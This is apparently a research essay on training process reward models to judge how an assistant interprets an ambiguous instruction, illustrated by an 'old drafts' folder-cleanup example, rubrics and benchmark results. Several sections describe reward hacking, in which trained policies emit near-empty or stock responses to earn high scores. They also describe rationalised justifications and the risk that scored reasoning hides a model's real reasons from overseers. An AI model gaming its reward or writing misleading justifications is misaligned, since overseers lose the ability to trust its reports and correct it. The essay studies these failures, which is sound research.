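Models' scores on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with their scores on AIME 25, a mathematics competition, or on three other general benchmarks. With only 14 models, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation, but it gives no evidence that skill at mathematics carries over to reasoning about dilemmas.

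### Step-level principles without a key

*MoReBench* scores a complete piece of reasoning and wasn't built to train a PRM. *FaithMed* and the method of Xie and colleagues score steps but rely on an answer key. A team could combine these approaches by writing a few general principles for interpretation, assigning them to steps by context as *FaithMed* does, and dropping the advantage for the final answer. With general principles, the team also wouldn't have to write new criteria for every instruction.

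*FaithMed*'s results don't show whether the criteria would work without a final answer to score. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the criteria had about a twentieth of the final answer's weight. Without the final answer, the criteria would have all the weight, and any flaw in them would matter far more. *FaithMed* warns that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

General principles also need interpreting. The five judge models that applied rules from Claude's constitution often disagreed, and the criterion "gives adequate support for its reading" could cause the same kind of disagreement as "respects freedom of thought". The team would need to define "adequate" and give examples of both adequate and inadequate support.

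### Six criteria for the shared folder

A rubric for the shared-folder instruction could contain these items:

1. The response names at least two readings of "old".
2. The alternative reading is one that a competent reader could hold here, and it would affect different files.
3. The reason for the chosen reading comes from the instruction or context and favours it over the alternative.
4. The response deals with the best evidence for the alternative.
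5. Its statements about the files are correct.
6. It archives the files or asks the user before deleting anything.

No item specifies which reading is right. If item 3 required the response to notice that the client clause favours "superseded", a good argument for another reading would fail just for reaching a different conclusion.

Suppose most responses choose "superseded", but last week the user complained that half the folder was left over from last year. One assistant writes a careful argument for the less popular reading:

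- "Old" may mean old by date or superseded by a later version. The complaint about last year's files favours date. The mention of the client could favour "superseded", but a client's visit is also a reason to clear out clutter.
- Eleven drafts are from last year.
- I will archive them and ask before deleting any.

There are actually twelve such drafts, so the assistant has made a small factual error. Another assistant reaches the popular reading by a bad argument:

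- "Old" may mean superseded or old-fashioned. Drafts are usually short, so it means superseded.
- Nine drafts have a later version.
- I will archive them and ask before deleting any.

Its count is correct.

| Item | Weight | Careful argument, less popular reading | Weak argument, popular reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names two readings | 1 | Met | Met |
| 2. Realistic alternative | 2 | Met | Not met |
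| 3. Reason favours the choice | 3 | Met | Not met |
| 4. Deals with contrary evidence | 2 | Met | Not met |
| 5. Correct facts | 2 | Not met | Met |
| 6. Archives or asks first | 2 | Met | Met |
| Score | 12 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

The careful response scores higher because of items 2, 3 and 4. If the team kept only items 1, 5 and 6, which are the easiest to check, the weak response would score 5 out of 5 and the careful one 3 out of 5. Labels from rollouts would also favour the weak response, because most completions choose "superseded".

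The items also score each step separately. Items 1 to 4 apply to the step in which the assistant chooses a reading, where the careful response earns 8 of 8 points and the weak one earns 1. Item 5 applies to the count and item 6 to the plan. A PRM trained on these scores could learn that the careful response has a counting error but no fault in its interpretation.

Items 2, 3 and 4 matter most and are also the hardest to judge. Someone could argue that last year's drafts are probably superseded too, so the complaint doesn't favour either reading and the careful response fails item 3. The rubric narrows the disagreement to one piece of evidence but doesn't settle it.

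### Comparing two candidate steps

Labellers who can't agree on how much support is enough may still agree on which of two steps has more. A team could show them two candidate steps that continue the same partial response and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from such choices, gives each step a score $u$ and predicts the probability that people prefer step $a$ to step $b$ as

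$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(u_a - u_b)$$

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being chosen. The PRM learns the scores that best fit the recorded choices, so nobody has to set a threshold for "adequate support".

If one step in a pair argues for "superseded" and the other for "old by date", labellers may just pick the reading they prefer. A fairer comparison uses two steps that defend the same reading. Labellers should rank step 2, which argues from the client clause, above "Drafts are usually short, so 'old' means superseded", even if they think the user meant old by date. These comparisons train the PRM to judge the quality of arguments without biasing it towards one reading.

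But the PRM would then learn little about which reading to choose. The better of two steps may still be poor, and comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 judgments, while scoring each separately takes eight. A sensible approach would be to use written criteria for most steps and reserve comparisons for items like item 3, where labellers disagree about the threshold.

### Whether the dispute just moves to the criteria

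A sceptic could say that written criteria don't remove disagreement about interpretation, because people who would have argued about a reasoning step will instead argue about a criterion or whether it belongs on the list.

*MoReBench* gives this objection some support. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the 11,450 criteria for the benchmark's 500 public dilemmas. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include, without being tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that failed this test and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, although experts had written them and other experts had reviewed them. Under the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

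The wording of a criterion also affected how often responses met it. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of human-written and model-written criteria that made the same or a similar moral point. Responses met the model's version 89.4% of the time and the human's version 81.4%. The human versions often added a condition, such as requiring a solution to be "suitable and humane".

Higher scores don't show that the new criteria are better, because removing a condition makes any criterion easier to meet. The same worry arose when He and colleagues reduced disagreement by changing "oppose" to "not condone". The new criteria also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 11.7 points to 7.6. Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately weak, average and strong arguments, which the original criteria distinguished. Scoring those arguments with the new criteria would show whether the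 rewriting removed unfair conditions or useful ones.

Zhu and Lazar found that model-written rubrics covered 84% to 89% of the content of human-written ones and added many other criteria. A large share of these additions concern presentation. For instance, 816 require the response to connect its reasoning to its conclusion, compared with 102 of the criteria found only in human rubrics. Human writers more often added specific consequences, such as effects on someone's career. A team that used only model-written criteria might therefore get a rubric that favours presentation.

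The strongest argument for written criteria is that people can debate them once, publish them and reuse them. Because Chiu and colleagues published the *MoReBench* criteria, Zhu and Lazar could criticise them and measure the effect of their changes. An outsider can't easily do that with a step labelled only 0. A team that changes a criterion can also have the judge rescore every step in the dataset, whereas correcting a label fixes only one step.

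This reply works best for criteria that many cases share. *MoReBench* has about 23 criteria per dilemma, so its users would have to debate thousands of criteria. The six folder items would need few changes for another ambiguous instruction, but words such as "competent reader" leave the judge more to decide in each case. A team could keep the general items fixed and publish a growing list of decided examples under each. For instance, the dispute over last year's drafts would become an example under item 3, with the arguments on both sides, so later labellers wouldn't have to start again.

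## Using step scores to choose answers and to train a model

Suppose a team has a PRM that scores each step of an assistant's reasoning about the shared folder. The team can use it to pick the best of several sampled responses or to train the assistant to write responses that score higher. Both uses require combining the step scores into a judgment of the whole response, and the usual methods penalise an assistant for changing its mind.

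### Combining the scores

Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, penalises long responses. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, but twenty give only 0.36. This makes some sense for a competition solution, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake that ruins the answer. It makes less sense in the folder example, where an assistant that compares two readings, checks the files and considers an objection writes more steps than one that acts on its first impression, and the extra steps mostly make a bad deletion less likely.

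Taking the lowest score avoids this automatic decline, but it still penalizes long responses. Suppose the PRM wrongly gives a low score to one sound step in twenty, at random. The chance that a sound response contains at least one such step is 23% with five steps and 64% with twenty. Averaging is fairer to long responses, but it can hide a serious mistake. Nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.1 average about 0.91, close to the 0.95 of a flawless response.

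On exam questions, how step scores are combined matters little. Lee and colleagues used one PRM to choose the best of 16 responses to MMLU-Pro questions, and repeated the test with five policy models. On average, the chosen answer was right 65.4% of the time when responses were ranked by their lowest step score, 65.2% by the product of their step scores, 64.5% by the last step's score and 64.1% by the average.

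### Four reward models under one protocol

That test was part of a larger comparison, which is the best evidence so far on whether step scores help outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of reward model from the same starting models:

- a discriminative ORM, which reads the whole response and outputs one number;
- a discriminative PRM, which outputs a number for each step, with the lowest counting as the score of the response;
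- a generative ORM, which writes a critique of the response and ends with a yes or no;
- a generative PRM, which writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first one it thinks is wrong, and then gives a yes or no.

A generative reward model's score is the probability it assigns to "yes", averaged over ten or more sampled critiques. The training examples were critiques written by another model, QwQ-32B, and included only those whose verdicts matched the known labels.

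In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier work. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, both generative models beat both discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. Lee and colleagues trained the mathematical ORMs on PRM800K, counting a response as right only if the human labellers had accepted every step, rather than judging it by its final answer. This part of the study therefore shows what is lost by merging good step labels into one label per response, but not how an ORM trained on an answer key would have done.

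For the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the ORMs learned from final answers and the PRMs from the VersaPRM step labels. The table gives accuracy when each model chose among 16 responses.

| Policy model | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
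| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The discriminative PRM did no better than the discriminative ORM, although it was trained with a label for every step up to the first error. The generative ORM was the best in every row. Lee and colleagues conclude that generative PRMs are "not competitive", which is a little too strong. The generative PRM averaged about 1.3 points less than the discriminative PRM with four responses to choose from, but they were level with 16.

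The generative ORM had one advantage unrelated to how it scores, because the filter left it about 172,000 training critiques, compared with 94,000 for the generative PRM. But it is slow, taking about 0.057 seconds to score a response, over a hundred times as long as a discriminative model.

### Errors that grow with length

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the PRMs' poor results, and the first is that a PRM's errors accumulate over a long response. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct if all the earlier steps are, and let $\hat u_t$ be the PRM's estimate. If the score of a response is the product of its step scores, the error in its logarithm is a sum:

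$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\log \hat u_t - \log u_t)$$

If the errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their variances add up to $\sigma^2 T$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the total is typically off by 0.22 after five steps and 0.45 after twenty, so the score is wrong by a factor of about 1.25 in the first case and 1.56 in the second. The theorem in the paper also allows errors in nearby steps to offset one another partly:

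$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Here $k$ is the greatest distance between steps whose errors can be related, and $\rho$ limits how strongly two of them can offset each other. If $\sigma^2$ exceeds $2k\rho$, the error grows with $T$. The matching theorem for ORMs gives a bound that doesn't depend on length.

The theorems explain less than they seem to. The bound for ORMs follows almost directly from assuming that the random part of an ORM's error doesn't grow with length, and whether it does is the point in dispute. The proof for PRMs applies to multiplying the step scores, but the experiments used the lowest score. The proof also assumes that if the final step is correct, every earlier step was correct too, so it doesn't cover responses that contain an early mistake but end correctly.

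The measurements are more persuasive. As responses got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at judging whether the final answer was right. Long responses tend to come from hard questions, but all four models judged the same responses, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. A comparison between subjects gives weaker support. The generative PRM's gain over majority voting was smaller in subjects with longer responses (a correlation of −0.61), but the discriminative PRM's gain was almost unrelated to length (−0.06). The correlations for the two ORMs were positive, but with only 14 subjects they could easily be due to chance.

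### Noisy step labels

The second explanation is that the step labels outside mathematics are unreliable because a language model wrote them. To test how much bad labels could hurt performance, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. The discriminative PRM got much worse, while the generative PRM held up well.

Random flips may understate the problem for interpretation, where a judge model's errors would probably follow a pattern that the PRM could learn.

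To improve the VersaPRM labels, the researchers also had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the steps again, which replaced about 60% of the labels. The discriminative PRM's accuracy with 16 responses rose only from 65.6% to 66.6%. Either the labels were not the main problem, or the new labels had many of the same faults.

The generative PRM seems to have been hurt by the filter instead. The filter kept a critique only if it matched the known label at every step up to the first error, and QwQ-32B's critiques of long responses rarely did. In law, the filter kept 23% of the critiques for the generative PRM and 52% for the generative ORM, whose critiques had to match only one label. The generative PRM therefore trained mostly on shorter responses than it later had to judge, and it gained least in the subjects where this mismatch was largest. But when the researchers relaxed the filter, the mismatch fell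 by about a third and accuracy rose by only half a point, so the filter is probably only part of the cause.

A team that used this filter for interpretation would lose much of the data it needs. QwQ-32B's judgments would often differ from the labels on contested steps, and responses that weighed two readings at greater length would contain more of those steps. The filter would mostly keep short responses to clear instructions.

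### Responses that recover from a mistake

Lee and colleagues separately tested the four models on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The PRMs did particularly badly, and a larger PRM did worse than a smaller one, while larger ORMs did better. The researchers think that larger PRMs more closely reflect the assumption in their training data that nothing after a mistake can be right.

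The ORMs might have done well by memorizing the answers to well-known problems. To check, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other responses and kept the final step. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, so their scores depended on the reasoning as well as the answer.

Whether the PRMs failed here depends on what they are for. These are almost certainly the same 521 solutions that the Alibaba team used to test whether a PRM can find a wrong step behind a right answer. A PRM that rejects a solution at the faulty step passes that test but fails this one, where any rejection counts as an error. Neither test separates solutions that correct their mistakes from those that reach the right answer by luck, such as the GSM8K solution with "2 days in a day".

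An interpretation dataset has to make that distinction. Suppose an assistant writes the following about the folder:

1. "Old" probably means old by date.
2. But one of the files that are old by date is the only signed copy.
3. The user would hardly want to lose that before the client looks, so "old" more likely means superseded.
4. I will archive the superseded drafts and ask about the signed copy.

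A PRM might give these steps 0.4, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. The lowest score is 0.4 and the product is 0.31. If the assistant had left out its first guess and begun with the signed copy, the lowest score would be 0.9 and the product 0.77. The reasoning, the choice and the action are the same in both cases, so the assistant scores lower only because it stated its first guess.

The first-error rule makes this worse, because a negative label on step 1 would keep the whole correction out of the training data. Gadetsky and colleagues build the same rule into their unsupervised method by prompting the language model to mark every step after an incorrect one as incorrect too. In mathematics this simplifies labelling and seldom does much harm, since a wrong factorisation usually makes the later steps wrong. A first reading is more like a hypothesis, which a careful reader should revise when new evidence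 turns up.

### Labelling the steps after an error

In *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a mistake in one step doesn't automatically make the later steps wrong. The paper describes a PRM trained to check biological protocols, which are ordered instructions for an experiment. Each step lists an action, the materials and the conditions. A step is wrong if any of these doesn't suit the experiment, or if the step relies on something that no earlier step has provided.

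In one example, a protocol for assembling a genome should align the raw DNA reads with a draft assembly, but a corrupted version aligns the draft with itself. The remaining steps are unchanged, and the labelling rule doesn't count them as wrong just because they follow an error. It also doesn't count a step as wrong just because it differs from the reference protocol, since researchers can often do an experiment in more than one way.

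The model also reads the complete protocol before it scores any step. For each step, it combines its internal representation at the end of that step with the one at the end of the whole protocol. When Shao and colleagues removed this information about the ending, the F1 for finding wrong steps fell from 76.4 to 73.2. A PRM for interpretation with the same design could score step 1 above as a tentative guess that the assistant later withdrew, which the usual left-to-right PRM can't do.

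The final version scored 76.9 on a test set of 2,649 protocols, compared with 39.7 for VersaPRM, which was not trained on protocols. The final version was weakest at detecting steps that rely on something not yet provided, finding only 49% of them. That is a concern for interpretation, where many bad steps rely on a reading the assistant never established.

The test was also easier than the folder in several ways. A language model created the errors by altering sound protocols, no protocol had more than seven steps, and only 32 of those in the test set contained more than one error. No protocol included a correction of an earlier mistake, so the results show that a PRM can accept sound steps after an error, but not that it can recognise a good correction.

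Labelling each step on its own creates another problem, because the steps after a serious misreading may all be sound. If an assistant takes "old drafts" to mean everything in the folder, it can still list the files accurately and make a plan that follows from that reading. Averaging the step scores would then give a dangerous response a good score. Shao and colleagues train a separate output for the whole protocol, so they do not have to derive the overall verdict from the step scores. A team working on instructions could do the same, or it could count only the assistant's final reading and the steps that depend on it. The second option would ignore a first guess that the assistant withdrew but still lower the score for a bad final reading.

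### Why an ORM doesn't solve the problem

Lee and colleagues recommend a generative ORM when responses are long, recoveries are common or labels are noisy. Interpretive reasoning meets all three conditions, but the recommendation can't be followed directly because they used an answer key to label the responses and to decide which critiques to keep. In the folder example, someone would first have to ask the user for the correct answer.

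Even then, a label based on the state of the folder couldn't distinguish between the two assistants in the opening section, and a label based on the user's intended reading would penalise some sensible arguments.

A team could still borrow the form of a generative ORM by having a judge read the whole response, write a critique and then score how the response handles the instruction, using criteria like those in the previous section. Nobody has compared the four types on responses without an answer key, so it is unknown whether this would keep the advantage seen on exam questions.

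### More samples don't fix a lenient scorer

When a team chooses among sampled responses, accepting a bad one does more damage than rejecting a good one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, show this for a scorer that either accepts or rejects a whole response. If a share $p$ of the responses are good, and the scorer accepts every good response and a share $\alpha$ of the bad ones, then the chance of choosing a good one approaches

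$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

as the number of samples grows. Suppose half of the assistant's responses read the instruction well, and the scorer also accepts a fifth of the others. The limit is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and sampling a thousand more responses won't raise it. If the scorer instead accepts no bad responses but rejects half of the good ones, each response has a 25% chance of being good and accepted. With 16 samples, the chance of finding at least one such response is about 99%.

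PRMs for mathematics tend to accept incorrect steps, which is more harmful than rejecting correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 95% of the correct steps on the PRMBench test but rejected only 31% of the incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the step labels are positive although only 14% of the solutions are correct, so a PRM that accepts plausible steps will usually match the label.

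Their remedy is to train the PRM on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, so that it learns to rank the correct one higher. This reduced the share of wrong steps it accepted on PRMBench from 69% to 47%. To get more pairs without more labelling, they take a later step from the same solution and treat it as a wrong continuation at the earlier point, because it comes too soon. This works well when the steps have a natural order, as they mostly do in algebra. But an interpreter may sensibly state a tentative reading before looking for evidence, and these pairs would teach the PRM to penalize that.

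The theorem also treats all good responses as interchangeable. If "superseded" and "old by date" are both defensible, and the scorer wrongly rejects every argument for "old by date", the chosen response will still be good, but the assistant won't offer the "old by date" reading, however many responses the team samples.

### What a model learns from the scores

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the assistant itself. A common form rewards high-scoring text while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues give the standard solution for the probability of a step $y$ after such training:

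$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original probability, $r(y)$ is the PRM's score, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the assistant writes a specific argument about the client clause half of the time, and the PRM gives it 0.6 because labellers disagreed about it. In 5% of responses, the assistant instead writes a stock sentence such as "The purpose of the instruction clearly supports this reading", which the PRM gives 0.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds in favour of the stock sentence by $e^3$, or about 20, and it becomes twice as likely as the real argument.

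Training makes the model produce more of whatever the PRM overrates, even if the model has no intent to deceive. A PRM for interpretation would probably overrate confident, generic support for a reading. It would be harder to score well on than a reward for keywords, but it would have the same kind of flaw.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team abandoned PRMs for training partly because they inevitably lead to reward hacking, in which the policy model earns high scores without doing the task better. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes extra computing and complicates the work. The team found PRMs useful for ranking responses and guiding a search, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computing. The paper doesn't measure the hacking, so it is hard to tell how general the problem was.

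Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen models on the harder MATH problems, using step scores from two PRMs as the reward. One PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and the other, their unsupervised PRM, on labels derived from a language model's own probabilities. Both PRMs used the same base model and the same solutions. The reward for a response was roughly its lowest step score, a rule other researchers had introduced to delay reward hacking.

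| Policy model | Trained with the supervised PRM | Trained with the unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nearly empty responses from about iteration 30 | One correct opening step, then nothing, from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 iterations | No collapse in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred iterations | No collapse in 532 iterations |

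With the supervised PRM, the models learned to write little more than a line break. Such a response contains no wrong step, and it earned a reward of about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, the first model learned to give slightly better responses. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly split the equation into two cases but stopped there, and the PRM gave the response 0.99.

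When training did not collapse, the results were good. The smallest model averaged 47.3% on three mathematical benchmarks after training with the unsupervised PRM, compared with 43.2% after training on whether the final answer was right. With the supervised PRM, the model reached 45.8%, but only at the last checkpoint the researchers saved before training collapsed.

To find out why the unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit, they used its labels to train a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method. Qwen2.5-7B still exploited this one, but by writing the entire solution as one long step rather than by giving empty responses. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method, though the test involved only one policy model.

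Each of these tricks has an equivalent in the folder example. An assistant could leave out the step about what "old" means so that nobody can object to it. It could write one safe sentence saying that the word has two senses and stop there. Or it could put its readings, reasons and decision into a single paragraph, so that there is only one step the PRM could score low. A fixed list of required units would prevent the first two tricks. The third is a reason not to let the policy model decide where each step ends.

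Reward exploitation would be harder to detect in interpretive reasoning than in mathematics. Gadetsky and colleagues noticed the collapses because responses suddenly became short and the reward jumped, and they could also check final answers. An assistant that had learned a persuasive stock argument might still write responses of normal length, and there would be no answer key for checking whether its readings were getting worse. Mixing in some verified answers is a common precaution, but it didn't reliably help even in mathematics. When the researchers added a final-answer check for 10% of the data, the smallest model exploited the supervised PRM sooner than it had without the check.

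### Whether the written reason produced the choice

Even an assistant that isn't exploiting the PRM may not have chosen its answer for the reason it gives. It might settle on "superseded" because people in its training data usually tidy folders that way, and then mention the client clause because people tend to give reasons like that. Step 2 would read the same and get the same score.

A team can test this by deleting "before the client sees it" from the instruction. If the assistant still chooses "superseded" just as often but gives a new reason, the clause probably had little influence. The test isn't conclusive, because the clause and last week's complaint about outdated figures might each have been enough on its own to produce that choice. *JPO* used a similar test, changing one decisive fact in a criminal case, and the model did worse on it after training on explanations written backwards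 from a known judgment. So plausible explanations can be poor training for a model meant to respond to the facts.

A PRM for interpretation should give a low score to a step like the one in the loophole example, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly picked the more advantageous reading. In training, a model could raise that score by choosing the reading the user more plausibly meant, or by still choosing the advantageous one and writing a better reason for it, and the PRM can't distinguish between the two.

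Rewarding visible reasoning can make it less informative to the people who oversee a model. As a precaution, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes hiding the chain of thought, the model's working before it answers, from automated graders. A PRM that scores the chain of thought is an automated grader with access to it, so rewarding a model with those scores goes against this precaution.

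### The case for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, make a serious opposing argument that people should build AI systems out of steps they understand and supervise those steps directly. Many important tasks, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, have no outcome that anyone can measure in time to train on. A system that does learn from a measured outcome may satisfy the measure in ways its designers would reject, and this becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

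Both points apply to instructions. In the folder example, the easiest outcome to measure is whether the user complains. An assistant trained on that could learn to read instructions well, but it could also learn to delete only files that nobody will miss until much later. Hiding the reasoning from graders does not prevent this. Scoring steps may well be less risky than relying on a poor measure of the outcome, if that is the only alternative.

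But Stuhlmüller and Byun have in mind systems in which people design the steps and each step does a known part of the work, unlike a PRM applied to a free chain of thought. An office assistant could work similarly. One call to a model would list the possible readings, a second would choose one and give the reason, and a third would receive only the chosen reading and the list of files, and decide what to archive. The written reading would then determine the action, because the third call would have no other guidance. The reason given in the second call could still be a rationalisation.

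A compromise is to leave the chain of thought unscored and have the PRM score only a separate written justification. The assistant would state the reading it adopted, the best alternative, the evidence for its choice and what it plans to do. Labellers would judge these four short units instead of a long, untidy chain of thought, and the assistant could change its mind several times before writing them without lowering its score.

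An overseer could also still compare the chain of thought with what the assistant tells the user. If the assistant privately writes that archiving everything is quicker and then tells the user that the client clause requires it, the overseer can see the mismatch. This protection is imperfect because the same model writes both texts, and habits it learns from writing polished justifications may spread to its private reasoning. A team would have to check for that throughout training, for instance by counting how often the private reasoning mentions doubts or alternatives.

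A justification is also easier to fake than a chain of thought, since the assistant writes it after choosing an action. One way to limit this is to give a second model the justification without the proposed action and ask which files it would archive. If the second model often chooses different files, the justification doesn't explain the action and should get a low score. If it chooses the same files, the justification is enough to explain the action, although the assistant may have had another reason for it.

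## Testing the result and estimating what it costs at scale

A team that has trained a PRM for interpretation still has to test whether its scores are any good. In mathematics it could use *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions in which annotators with doctoral-level expertise marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there was none. The annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the data.

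In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark of 3,595 cases from science and logic. When annotators disagreed, they read one another's reasons over two rounds and revised their labels if persuaded. The team discarded only about 15% of its data, including every solution that still had no majority.

Neither benchmark's method would work for the shared folder, because there is no reference solution and the method would discard the cases of interest. Four other tests are possible, and a PRM should pass all of them, because a bad PRM could pass any single test.

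### Comparing scores with an expert panel

Ten experts who didn't label the training data could judge the steps of the folder response, using the same context as the PRM. If six accept step 2 (the client clause favours "superseded") and all ten accept step 3 (one file is the only signed copy), a good PRM should score step 2 at about 0.6 and step 3 at nearly 1.

The team can measure the average squared gap between the PRM's score $r$ and the share of the panel that accepts the step, $\hat q$. Even a perfect PRM wouldn't reach zero, because the panel is only a sample:

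$$\mathbb{E}[(r-\hat q)^2] = (r-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{m}$$

Here $q$ is the share of all suitable experts who would accept the step, and $m$ is the size of the panel. For step 2, with $q = 0.6$ and $m = 10$, the last term is 0.024. The team should subtract an estimate of this term, then check that the PRM beats a baseline that gives every step the average score.

The test steps should also come from instructions that don't appear in the training data. Even then, the test shows only that the PRM predicts what experts think. If the experts share a bias towards one reading, a PRM with the same bias can pass.

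### Changing one fact in the context

A PRM should also respond to the evidence. Suppose the team writes two versions of the context. In one, the user complained last week that a client had quoted a price the company dropped in May. In the other, the user complained about scrolling past last year's files. The PRM then scores the step "Given last week's complaint, 'old' means superseded" and a matching step for "old by date" in both contexts. A good PRM might give these scores (invented for illustration):

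| Context | "Superseded" | "Old by date" |
|---|---|---|
| Client quoted a dropped price | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Last year's files are in the way | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The preferred reading has changed even though the steps are worded the same. If the PRM gave 0.80 and 0.40 in both contexts, its scores would not reflect the complaint. The team should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the client's name, and check that the scores barely move.

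Experts should first confirm that each change reverses which reading has more support. *LeKUBE* (2024), a benchmark on updating legal knowledge, gives some idea of the work involved. Its annotators, recruited from law schools, altered a statute and wrote a question whose answer changed as a result. They completed four or five of these tasks an hour. At that speed, 300 pairs would take 60 to 75 hours, plus time for a second person to check them.

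A PRM could pass this test by matching words, such as linking "outdated" in a complaint to "superseded" in a step, so the complaints should avoid the vocabulary of the readings.

### Sound arguments for the less popular reading

The previous sections described a careful argument for "old by date" and a weak one for "superseded", the more popular reading. The careful argument should score higher, but a single pair can't show whether the PRM is responding to the quality of the argument or to its length. A better test uses four versions of similar length, again with invented scores:

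| | "Superseded" (popular) | "Old by date" (less popular) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Poor argument | 0.60 | 0.20 |

This PRM passes, since 0.70 is higher than 0.60. A sound argument adds 0.40 to the score on average, but the popular reading adds 0.30. If experts think the context supports both readings about equally, the PRM has learned to give popularity substantial weight and might fail on a closer pair.

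The nearest equivalent in mathematics is a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. In *ProcessBench*, such solutions make up 3.5% of those with correct answers to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those with correct answers in the hardest part of the benchmark. A PRM that relies on the final answer will miss these errors, and a popular reading could mislead it in the same way.

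Someone still has to decide which arguments are sound, and people who favour "superseded" may judge arguments for the other reading too harshly. The team could have supporters of each reading rate all four arguments, and use only the ones whose ratings the two groups agree on.

### Asking the person who wrote the instruction

The most direct test is to ask users, before they see any reasoning, which files they meant. Suppose the team asks 300 people about their own instructions and 200 give a definite answer. If the PRM's highest-scoring reading matches 140 of those answers, the PRM's success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76%. Always choosing the policy model's most frequent reading might succeed 65% of the time, which is within that interval, so the team would need more users to show that the PRM does better.

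A mismatch can have causes other than the PRM. If the expert panel also chose the wrong reading, the context was probably misleading or incomplete. If the panel's reading matches the user's but not the PRM's, the PRM probably evaluated the evidence incorrectly. The 100 people without a definite answer belong in a separate group, since any of several readings might have suited them.

This test covers only steps that adopt or reject a reading, such as step 2. There seems to be no published evaluation of a PRM that uses users' answers in this way.

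### A judge model as the baseline

A PRM also has to beat a judge model that is given the instruction, the context and the whole response and asked for one score. This method is much simpler and needs no training labels. The team can run the same tests on both by comparing whole responses, giving the judge the same written criteria as the people who labelled the steps.

In mathematics, this baseline was hard to beat at first. When *ProcessBench* appeared in December 2024, the best publicly available PRM it tested scored 42.1 F1 at finding the first error. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model with only a prompt, scored 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. Those PRMs were much smaller than QwQ, and later ones have improved. A 7-billion-parameter PRM in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached 75.0.

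Sun and colleagues found that existing PRMs generalised poorly beyond mathematics to science and logic, while prompted models kept some ability to find errors there. The PRMs tended to miss errors, whereas the prompted models reported too many.

The judge can be a baseline in these tests, but it shouldn't also score them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that a test becomes circular if the same family of judge models provides both the training reward and the final evaluation. A PRM that performs no better than the judge could still be useful, because it may be cheaper to run and can locate the bad step.

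### What LegalRewardBench measures

The closest existing benchmark in law tests reward models on whole responses. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Each task has a reference answer and criteria written by legal annotators. A program or a judge model scored the responses, and five master's students in law then checked the resulting preferences. A reward model gets credit for choosing the better response in a pair, so random guessing would score 50%.

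| Reward model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General model with a prompt | 86.85% |
| GPT-5.5 | General model with a prompt | 83.66% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Fine-tuned, writes a judgement | 78.25% |
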